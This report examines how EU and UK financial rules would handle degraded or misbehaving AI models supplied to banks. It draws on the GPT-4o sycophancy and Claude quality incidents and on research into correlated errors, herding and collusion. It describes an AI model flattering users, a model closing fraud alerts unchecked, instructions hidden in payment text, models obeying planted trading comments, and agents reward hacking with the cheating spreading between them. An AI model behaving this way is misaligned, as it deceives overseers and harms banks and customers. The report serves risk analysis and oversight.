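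The Lead Overseer can demand information, investigate and inspect the provider's premises. If a provider refuses to supply information or allow access, the overseer can impose penalty payments until the provider cooperates. Inspections outside the EU are harder because they need the provider's consent and the host country's authorities must not object. A provider from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation, partly so that the authorities can enforce penalties. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that there is still some doubt about how much control this gives the authorities over American cloud companies. The same doubt would apply to American AI developers.

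If the overseer finds a weakness, it can issue a recommendation. The provider may decline it but has to explain why. If the explanation is missing or inadequate, the overseer can publish a notice of non-compliance. The penalty payments enforce the duties about information and access, so a provider doesn't incur them merely by rejecting a recommendation.

National supervisors then check whether banks that use the provider have dealt with the risks the overseer identified, and can require them to take further measures. As a last resort, according to Morgan Lewis, supervisors can make banks suspend their use of the service or end the contract. PwC Legal noted in July 2026 that the authorities had taken no enforcement action against any critical provider. It expects the real test to come when recommendations force firms across the sector to rewrite contracts.

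If a fraud model had become less accurate, the overseer could most easily justify recommendations about procedures. For example, it could ask the supplier to test every new version on known frauds, warn banks before installing it and keep the old version available for six months. These are all ways of managing ICT risk, which the overseer is there to assess.

Overseers would find it harder to recommend that the supplier make the model catch 80% of fraud again. The supplier could say that predictive accuracy is a commercial matter for it and its customers. It could also object that restoring an old version for everyone could make the model worse for customers outside finance. A general-purpose model may serve hospitals, shops and software companies, and under DORA, overseers must minimise disruption to such customers. This objection would be weaker if the supplier could offer banks a separate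 version.

Suspension could do more harm than the fault. In the earlier example, twenty banks faced £5 million of attempted fraud a day, and the bad version let £2 million through. If their supervisors made them switch the model off before they had a replacement, the whole £5 million could get through. The case for suspension is stronger if a model has started closing fraud alerts without investigating them, because switching it off stops the behaviour at once. The banks would then need enough staff to handle the alerts, including those the model had already closed.

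Under DORA, a national supervisor who suspects a problem with the model should rely on the Lead Overseer's assessment rather than monitor the supplier independently, and should agree any measures with the Lead Overseer in advance. This spares the supplier 27 separate investigations, but a supervisor with a suspicion has to go through the EU system before anyone examines the supplier.

### What an attack simulation can find

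All but the smallest firms must test the systems that support their critical or important functions at least once a year. DORA's suggested methods include vulnerability scans, source-code reviews, performance tests and scenario-based tests. A bank could use a performance test to check accuracy as well as speed, but nothing in the list requires it to measure mistakes.

The provisions on business continuity are more promising. Article 15 calls for technical standards under which firms test their continuity plans against scenarios where the quality of a critical function "deteriorates to an unacceptable level". A bank could run such a test by giving its fraud team a month of past payments with fraud scores made deliberately less accurate, then timing how long the team takes to notice.

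Supervisors also require some firms, chosen for their importance and technology risks, to carry out threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Testers work out who might attack the firm and how, then imitate those attackers on its live systems. A supplier must take part when its service is in scope, and several banks can sometimes share one test of a supplier.

These tests can reveal a good deal about a model's weaknesses under attack. A tester might hide an instruction in the text of a payment to see if the model approves the payment. Testers could also take control of a model that handles fraud alerts and measure how many alerts it can close before anyone notices. The result would be useful even if no criminal ever tried the attack, because a misaligned model with the same permissions could do the same damage.

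However, the testers supply the bad intentions, so the exercise doesn't show whether the model would misbehave without an attacker. It also reveals little about drift, which can happen without one. If the supplier releases a new version every two months, a bank will use 18 versions in three years, and a penetration test might involve only one of them. More frequent tests wouldn't solve the problem, because testers look for ways past the bank's defences and have no particular reason to count missed frauds.

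### Guidance on AI since late 2025

BaFin, the German financial supervisor, published guidance on applying DORA to AI on 18 December 2025, titled *Orientierungshilfe zu IKT-Risiken beim Einsatz von KI in Finanzunternehmen*. It follows an AI system from development and testing through operation to retirement, and also covers cloud services and cyber and data security. According to Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026), firms should bring AI systems, particularly large language models, fully within their existing arrangements for governance, testing and suppliers. The BaFin guidance includes a case study of an institution that runs an assistant based on a language model.

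A German bank would therefore find it hard to argue that a hosted model falls outside DORA. But the guidance isn't binding and can't change the definition of an incident. It also shares DORA's emphasis on security. Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin issues guidance on ICT risks associated with the use of AI* describes the guidance's aim as keeping an AI system secure at every stage. That aim suits tampering with a model's training data better than a legitimate update that makes the model less accurate.

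In 2026 the European authorities focused on the danger that attackers would use frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In July the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, warned of systemic cyber risks from these models. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs, 2026) supported the warning. They followed it on 31 July with a joint statement on how firms should manage the risks under DORA, according to Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026).

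According to Pinsent Masons, the statement asks firms to consider automatic vulnerability scans, faster software fixes, separation between systems, and logging and behavioural monitoring to detect anomalies. Some of these measures would also help with a misbehaving model. If a model suddenly began closing fraud alerts ten times as fast as usual, monitoring for anomalies might catch it. A fall in accuracy would be much harder to notice, because the model would still return normal-looking scores at the usual rate.

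The authorities have also begun asking some critical providers how they assess and reduce the risks of frontier AI. They will use the answers to plan future oversight, according to Linklaters' *EU supervisors suggest how financial firms should prevent detect and manage AI*. They are free to ask how a provider checks its models for drift, but their public statements have mostly been about cyber-attacks. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* reports that the authorities consider DORA and the EU's AI Act together a solid foundation for managing cyber and AI risks.

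A European Central Bank paper of November 2026 came closer to addressing models that work but behave badly. According to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l'IA*, it describes how trouble could spread through an IT outage or similar investment decisions at many firms. It recommends that firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers, arrange alternatives and monitor their models more closely. A bank that followed this advice would be more likely to notice drift, but might still not have to report it.

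### The same fault in London and Frankfurt

Suppose a supplier under both regimes installs the bad fraud model at a bank in London and a bank in Frankfurt on the same night.

For the London bank's service, the supplier decides whether to report. UK law counts a service that isn't performing as intended as disruption, so the question is whether the disruption is serious. In Frankfurt, the bank decides, based on whether the fault compromised security or harmed a payment service. The UK definition is wider and fits this case better. But the Frankfurt bank is better placed than the supplier to learn how much fraud the model is missing, even if it decides that this isn't an incident.

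The regulators' powers differ even more. A UK regulator can order the supplier to restore the old version. The Lead Overseer can only recommend it, and if the supplier refuses, the strongest remaining measures apply to the banks. But DORA requires contracts for critical functions to include performance targets, so the Frankfurt bank is better placed to demand a minimum detection rate.

In January 2026 the European authorities and the three UK regulators signed a memorandum on cooperating to oversee critical suppliers, Business Quarter reported. If the supplier reported the fall in accuracy to the UK regulators, they could alert the Lead Overseer to a fault that no EU bank had been obliged to report.

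## Two changes that left the model online: GPT-4o and Claude in 2025

Two real cases in 2025 resembled the invented example of the fraud model that gets worse overnight. In April, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model too eager to agree with people. In August and September, faults in Anthropic's systems made some answers from its Claude models worse, although the models themselves hadn't changed. Both services stayed online, and both companies later explained what had gone wrong in enough detail to work out how the rules would have applied if a critical third party had supplied these models to banks.

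### GPT-4o: an update that users liked

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the model with a new version that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

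OpenAI makes such updates by training an existing model further. The model first learns from examples of good answers. It then writes its own answers, OpenAI scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. At the same time, OpenAI was changing how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

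Before the release, OpenAI tested the new version's behaviour and its skills in areas such as mathematics and coding, with generally good results. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. A small number of ChatGPT users also tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some of the experts who try out each model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but it hadn't told these experts to look for it, and no test in the release process measured it.

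OpenAI had to weigh a few experts' doubts against good scores and happy users. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was less reassuring than it looked, because the model had been trained partly to win thumbs-up ratings and would probably do well in a trial that measured much the same thing.

OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

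Suppose a critical third party made the same change to a model that fraud analysts at twenty banks use for a second opinion. An analyst writes that a payment looks harmless and asks whether the model agrees. The new version agrees more often, including when the analyst is wrong.

In the UK this would count as disruption, since OpenAI said the model was behaving in unintended ways. But the supplier would have to report it only if it was serious, and could well argue that five days of over-agreeable advice wasn't. Under EU rules, it is hard to see how the update compromised security.

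The banks might also take longer than OpenAI did to notice a problem. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about all kinds of subjects, so someone soon notices odd behaviour. A few hundred analysts would produce far fewer complaints, and some might prefer the new version, as ChatGPT's trial users did.

Requirement 5, the UK duty to test and approve changes, suits this case well. The update had a known date, test results, a decision to release and an earlier version to go back to. A regulator who asked for the file could have read the testers' doubts alongside the good scores. The duty might not have prevented the release, because OpenAI did test the update and most of the evidence was favourable. It might have done more to improve communication, since OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected fairly subtle effects, and its release notes gave too little detail.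 A bank that knew the date could have compared its analysts' decisions before and after the update.

Restoring the old version ended the bad advice within a day or so. The banks would still have had to find the payments their analysts had wrongly released in the meantime.

### Claude: three faults at once

Anthropic runs Claude on chips made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and sells it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explained that three separate bugs had made Claude's answers worse.

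| Fault | Effect | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Some requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer documents | 5 August to 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and computer code contained errors | 25 August to 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | Claude sometimes overlooked the likeliest next word | 26 August to 5 September (12 September for one older model) |

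The misrouting at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). It affected some people much more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

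The word-selection fault came from a flaw in the compiler, the program that turns code into instructions for the chip. A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is, then picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find those words, and the compiler flaw sometimes made this method drop the best candidate. A workaround from December 2024 masked the problem until 26 August 2025, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then came and went depending on what the chip had just been doing, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

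Users started complaining in early August, but at first their reports looked like the usual grumbling. Complaints grew more frequent towards the end of the month and jumped on the 29th, though Anthropic didn't immediately connect the jump with the routine change it had made that day. On 12 September, 38 days after the misrouting began, the company announced that it had found the root causes, according to its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025).

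Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each fault also affected different models and chips at different rates, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. Privacy controls slowed the diagnosis further by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

Mike Hearn, in an online comment that InfoQ quoted, was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. This criticism is fair for the word-selection bug, where one operation was returning wrong results, although unit tests can also miss a bug that comes and goes. They would have been less useful against the misrouting, because the servers were working as configured but receiving the wrong requests.

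If a critical third party had been supplying Claude to banks, it would have had little reason to report anything for most of August, because few people would call a fault serious if it lowered quality in fewer than one request in a hundred. The case for reporting became much stronger at the end of the month, when Anthropic still hadn't found the cause. The UK definition of an incident includes a series of linked events, but the three overlapping faults had separate causes. The supplier could therefore treat each one as a minor problem, even though a customer would experience them together as a month of poor service.

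A bank's exposure also depended on where it bought the model. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected fewer than 0.0004%. McAllister wrote that the other two faults didn't reach those services. A regulator that oversaw the two cloud companies but not Anthropic would have seen almost nothing wrong, while banks that bought directly from Anthropic could have been affected much more.

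Requirement 5 would formally have applied to Anthropic's changes, but it fits them less well than it fits the GPT-4o update. None of them introduced a new model, so a supplier might well test them only for speed and stability. The change of 29 August was harmless in itself and did damage only because an older fault was already present, so even a careful test of that change might have missed the problem.

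An outage drill wouldn't have exposed any of the faults. Reversing the changes worked, but engineers first had to identify which ones to reverse. For Sonnet 4, they undid the word-selection change as a precaution, although they could not reproduce the fault in that model.

### Claude Code and GPT-5.6 in 2026

Users of Claude Code complained again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the software around the model:

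- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning that Claude did by default, because long pauses were making the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released an update that was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later step, so Claude carried on working while forgetting why it had chosen its approach. Engineers fixed this on 10 April.
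- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later included one that showed a 3% drop in quality. The company withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The forgetting bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. As in 2025, the company at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and credited users with supplying the examples that led to the fixes. Some customers had lost patience by then. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

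These changes didn't affect the API that other companies' software uses to call Claude directly. A bank that sent its payments straight to the model would have noticed no difference, but one whose programmers relied on Claude Code might have ended up with worse software, perhaps including its payment software.

Around 20 August 2026, some ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-5.6 began reporting that a smaller model, GPT-5.5-mini, was answering them. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer posted details of a request for GPT-5.6 that had gone to GPT-5.5-mini without warning. Another user wrote in *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?* that OpenAI had acknowledged and fixed a fault affecting about 3% of requests in two of its more powerful modes. But a reply in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), apparently from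 OpenAI's staff, attributes some limits on access to checks on account activity. There is much less evidence here than for Claude Code, and a deliberate policy may have affected some of these users.

### How many mistakes it takes to be sure

In all these cases, people suspected a problem well before anyone could prove it. A bank would have the same difficulty proving a problem, even if its staff regularly checked the model's work.

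Suppose a hosted model sorts a bank's fraud alerts and gets 2% of them wrong before an update and 3% wrong after it. The bank's staff recheck 100 randomly chosen alerts a day, so they find about two mistakes a day at first and about three after the update. They could learn very little from one day's figures, because the number of mistakes often goes from two to four by chance.

How long they need depends on how sure they want to be. Statisticians often use a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. They also often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. If the error rate is p₁ before the update and p₂ afterwards, the number of checked cases needed from each period is roughly:

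n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For a rise from 2% to 3%, this gives 7.84 × 0.0487 ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 cases. At 100 checks a day, the bank needs 38 days after the update, as well as 3,800 checked cases from before it. If the model sorts 10,000 alerts a day, it will make 3,800 extra mistakes in that time.

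| Error rate rises from 2% to | Cases needed before and after | Days of checking after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | About 13,800 each | 138 |
| 3% | About 3,800 each | 38 |
| 4% | About 1,100 each | 11 |
| 10% | About 130 each | Less than 2 |

A bank that has already checked enough alerts to know the old error rate almost exactly needs only about 1,750 cases after the update, which takes less than 18 days. But the calculation also assumes that the bank makes a single comparison at the end. If it repeats the test every morning, a false alarm becomes much more likely, so it has to require stronger evidence each time. If frauds take a month to confirm, all these waiting times grow by a month.

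Partial faults are far harder to detect. Suppose a bank had been using Sonnet 4 in August 2025, and the model got half of all misrouted requests wrong, which is probably pessimistic. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the bank's overall error rate would have risen from 2% to about 2.4%. To detect that rise, its staff would have had to check about 23,000 cases from each period, or seven and a half months of work. The fault stayed at that level for just over three weeks. At the peak misrouting rate on Amazon's cloud service, they would have needed more than eleven years.

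An outage is much easier to spot, because a failed request returns an error that a computer can count. At 17:23 GMT on 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to fail. Anthropic posted a public notice six minutes later and ended the problem within two hours (*Elevated errors across many models*, 2026). It posted a notice about another outage that September after seven minutes (*Elevated errors for multiple models*, 2026). The June outage affected a smaller share of requests than the misrouting did in its worst hour.

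### Pinning, notices, daily tests and rollback

A bank can protect itself from a bad update by asking its supplier to keep it on one fixed version of the model, which is called pinning. If the GPT-4o update had been made to a banking product, a bank on a pinned version would have kept the old model and could have taken its time testing the new one. But pinning lasts only until the supplier retires the old version, and a pinned fraud model becomes outdated while criminals change their methods.

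Pinning also keeps only the model unchanged. It would not have prevented the Claude faults of 2025, which came from the systems that served the model, or the changes to Claude Code in 2026. If the GPT-5.6 users were right, even a request that names a particular version may not reach it. A bank should therefore record which model the supplier says answered each request, although this would not reveal a fault in the serving software.

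Advance notice of changes lets a bank know when to check for problems, but a supplier can give useful notice only if it recognises that a change matters. OpenAI thought its update was too subtle to announce, and Anthropic would have been unlikely to warn customers about a routine change to its servers. If suppliers announced every such change, banks would probably stop reading the notices.

Users may also do little when they are told about a change. Anthropic told Claude Code users that it was reducing the default amount of reasoning, explained why, and let them change it back. Most kept the new default, many complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, and the company took almost five weeks to reverse the decision. Notice is more useful to a bank that already has a test ready to run.

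The most useful test is probably a daily run through a fixed set of old cases, like the nightly test on archived frauds in the earlier example. Because staff don't have to check the answers, the test can cover thousands of cases a night. It also needs fewer cases, because the old and new versions are run on the same ones and only those where their results differ matter. If the new version gets 1.5% of cases newly wrong and 0.5% newly right, its error rate has risen by one percentage point, and about 1,600 cases are enough to detect that rise at the same significance and power.

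Daily tests can even find a small partial fault. Detecting the early misrouting would take 23,000 cases, which a bank running 4,000 a night would collect in about six nights. But the test requests would have to take the same route as the bank's real ones. If they all went to a healthy server, follow-up requests would tend to stay there and the results would look fine. Anthropic drew a similar lesson after the 2025 faults and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

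A test can still miss whatever its designers didn't think of. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and Anthropic's usual tests missed the harm from its word limit. Banks already have to validate their own models, and are better placed than a developer to write tests about fraud. But tests based on old cases don't include new scams, so staff also have to continue their slower checks.

The obvious remedy for a bad update is rollback, which means returning to the previous version. OpenAI did this in about a day once it had decided to. The supplier must have kept the old version and must know which change to reverse. Identifying that change was the hard part for Anthropic. Rollback can also bring back whatever problem the update was meant to solve, and it doesn't help when criminals have changed their methods but the model hasn't changed.

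Rollback also doesn't correct decisions the bank has already made. If the bank has kept its requests and the model's answers, it can rerun the affected cases on the restored version and have staff review those where the answers differ. That could save it from reopening every alert of the past month.

Several banks could find a fault faster by pooling their results. If twenty banks each check 100 alerts a day on the same model, together they check 3,800 within two days, which would take one bank 38 days. The banks would need to count mistakes the same way, and someone would have to collect the figures. The supplier could do it, but it may not want to publicize its errors, so a regulator or an industry body might be a better choice.

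## Many firms, one model: correlated errors and herding

Pooling results would also show whether banks are missing the same frauds, which no bank can tell from its own results. If they all make the same mistakes, a small error rate that would otherwise do little damage can threaten the whole system.

Suppose ten banks use AI to screen payments, and each bank's model has a 2% chance of missing any given new type of scam. Criminals invent fifty new types a year. Together the banks will average ten misses a year (50 × 10 × 2%), whether or not they share a model.

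If the banks use ten models that fail independently, about nine scams a year get past at least one bank, but the chance that a particular scam gets past all ten is 0.02¹⁰, or about one in 100 million billion. If the banks share one model, one scam in an average year gets past all ten banks and the other 49 get past none. The middle column below shows an intermediate case, in which the ten models succeed or fail together on half of all scams and independently on the rest.

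| For each new scam | Ten independent models | Ten partly similar models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of banks that miss it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one bank misses it | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that all ten miss it | Almost zero | 1% | 2% |

Sharing a model therefore makes misses rarer, but each one affects many more banks. If only one bank in ten misses a scam, the other nine can warn it, but if all ten miss it, no bank can warn the others until customers complain. Criminals will also put far more effort into a scam once they find that it works at every bank.

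### Different models, similar mistakes

Banks can reduce the risk of shared errors by buying from different developers, but only if the developers' models fail on different cases. There is now a good deal of evidence that they often fail on the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the AI company HuggingFace, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On HuggingFace, where most questions had more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

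Models agreed more often on wrong answers if they shared a developer or architecture, or were similar in size. So did more accurate models, even after controlling for those similarities. On Helm, this agreement was about 13.5 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and about 2 points higher when they shared a developer. On HuggingFace, the increases were 5 and nearly 7 points. One model from Google and one from the company Writer both failed on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer on almost all of them. Neither company had announced any connection, so a bank that bought both models would have thought it was getting independent answers.

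These figures don't show how often two models are wrong together. Two models might rarely fail on the same question, yet always choose the same wrong answer when they do. A fraud model that must either pass or stop a payment can be wrong about it in only one way, so two models that misjudge the same payment always make the same mistake. The relevant measure for fraud checks is therefore how often both fail.

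Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers to a question and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means errors are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. If two models are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.6% of questions, compared with nearly 5% if the correlation is 0.56.

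The researchers also used a standard formula to convert a group of n similar models into an equivalent number of independent ones, where ρ is the average correlation between errors:

n_eff = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If ten banks used ten models with the same correlation, the industry's total misses would vary about as much as if it had 1.7 independent models. Adding more such models could never raise this figure above 1 ÷ 0.56, or about 1.8.

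The difficulty of the questions seems to explain little of the correlation between leading models' errors. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the results of weaker models, the correlation barely changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Leading models from different companies were about as alike in their errors as those from the same company. But their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small, freely downloadable models. A bank might therefore learn more from adding a cheap, small model than from adding another leading one, though the small model would raise many false alarms.

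Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, found a similar pattern in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to a gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining variation was more alike among more capable models. Sharing a developer made no clear difference, but with only 21 pairs of models, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Averaging the decisions of any number of such models would remove only about half of the remaining variation.

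Other evidence needs more caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Sensible forecasters also tend to be wrong together when something unlikely happens, so these correlations would be more informative alongside a figure for human forecasters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, compared 24 models on multiple-choice tests and traced much of the pattern in their errors to a preference for particular answer letters, mainly in one small model. That preference can't easily explain why the most accurate models agree most.

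None of these researchers tested fraud detection. Banks also give models their own instructions and data, which might make errors less alike. But Kim and colleagues' test on job applications suggests how similar models could affect a whole market. They simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the best quarter of applicants for interview. If the employers had picked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have been rejected by all 20. With the models, about 20% were. Some of those were probably poor candidates, but if every bank's model refused the same borrowers, a lender would also have to ask whether they were really poor risks.

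### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Economists use "herding" for something narrower than making the same mistake. A trader herds by ignoring his own information and copying other traders.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested language models on an experiment that other economists had run with 32 financial professionals. Traders deal in an asset that turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees the price and the earlier trades, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. Four models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon followed their hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, while the professionals followed theirs in 46% to 51%. The models made the same trade regardless of the hint in at most 9% of decisions, and in those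 cases they traded against the crowd.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the models were partly just ignoring useful evidence. In one round the price had reached 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 with a good hint and 30 with a bad one, so it would buy in the first case and sell in the second. It ignored the earlier purchases, which were also evidence that the asset was valuable. With that evidence included, the asset was worth 96 with a good hint and 83 with a bad one, so buying was profitable either way.

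When the researchers explained to the models how to make the most profitable decisions, the models began to herd. In a later presentation of the study, Hansen and Lee (2026) reported that profitable herding rose from 0% to 47% of decisions and that the average expected payoff roughly quadrupled. A trading firm would have a strong incentive to give its model the same explanation.

The models in the experiment also shared a weakness. When green stood for good news and red for bad, they followed their hints 99% of the time. With the colours reversed, they did so only 51% of the time and made outright errors in a quarter of decisions. They had presumably learned the usual meaning of the colours from human writing, as any model trained on similar text might.

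A low rate of herding doesn't guarantee varied trades. Each trader in the experiment had a private hint, but real firms often read the same news, and similar models could respond to it identically without copying anyone. Hansen and Lee excluded this risk from their study. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports a different market experiment, in which language models kept prices closer to true value than people usually do but ended with more similar portfolios.

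Ross and colleagues tested how a simulated market behaves when its AI traders all read the same false news. They filled the market with copies of one model and some traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. With more AI traders, the price tracked the true value more closely. The researchers then gave every AI trader the same set of comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors reached five to seven times those in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

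This was a severe test because the comments were unanimous and also told the models to trade on the lower value. The result therefore partly measures how readily a model obeys planted instructions. Real news is more mixed, and a trader who knew the true value could profit by betting against the crowd. The experiment is most relevant to a false story that spreads before anyone has had time to check it.

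Copies of the same model don't always behave the same way. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated a fund with 30 AI investors who could withdraw their money or wait for a better return. Withdrawals forced the fund to sell assets at a loss, so waiting became less attractive as more investors left. Thirty copies of a DeepSeek model, given identical instructions, agreed when the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong. When the best choice depended on what the others did, some left and some stayed because they made different guesses about what the others would do.

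Simpler programs that learned by trial and error, by contrast, tended to withdraw together when the fund had some chance of paying nothing, even if waiting paid much more on average. Each time a program waited and got nothing, it lowered its estimate of what waiting was worth. After a run of bad luck it nearly always withdrew, so it rarely got the results that would have corrected its estimate. All 30 programs learned in the same way and developed the same bias toward withdrawing.

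It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to a real crisis. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents rely more on the crowd when markets are under stress. The Bank of England has said its own tests will cover herding during sell-offs (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

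### Programs that learn to collude

Trading programs can also coordinate in a way that makes money for their owners. The Wharton simulations mentioned earlier are about this kind of coordination, and *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes them in full.

In the simulated market, several traders have private information about what an asset is worth. A trader who buys heavily on this information pushes up the price, which reveals it to others. If all the informed traders hold back, they can keep buying cheaply at other people's expense. But each is tempted to buy a little more than the rest, so competition would normally end the arrangement.

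The researchers replaced these traders with programs that learned by trial and error. The programs made profits above the competitive level, with no agreement, communication or intention to collude. Sometimes they learned to respond to a suspicious price move by trading aggressively for a while, which made it unprofitable for any program to trade more aggressively than the others. In other conditions, they learned badly. When an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, the program became less willing to try another, much as defaults put the fund investors off waiting. Because the programs all had the same bias, they all avoided aggressive trading.

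In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) argued that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means having a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was none. This is a fair point about whether anyone has done wrong, but investors on the other side of the trades get worse prices either way. Dou told Fortune (2025) that financial regulators aim to keep markets competitive and efficient as well as stable.

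It is less certain whether the result would hold in a real market. Yang (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a discussion of the paper, notes that it examines how the programs behave in an endlessly repeated game once their learning has settled. Real markets may change too quickly for learning to settle, and firms enter, leave and retrain their programs. The simulations show that collusion can arise without a common supplier or a faulty product, but they can't show how often it does.

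### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents' behaviour can also become correlated when they see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly.

Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which contained a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tricks to get around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An honest agent would therefore fail the faulty test or report it, while a cheating agent could write code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer.

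When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their colleagues' work. Among those who saw a cheat that the system had labelled as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. These agents could see that the reviewer disapproved, but the rejected code also showed them how to pass the test.

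Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds, although no label marked cheating as acceptable. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

All the agents in these networks ran the same OpenAI model, so they had a common supplier. But seeing a cheat that had been accepted also made other OpenAI models, and small models from Meta and Alibaba, more likely to cheat. It did not have this effect on Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If a bank used models from several developers in one team, bad behaviour could therefore still spread between some of them.

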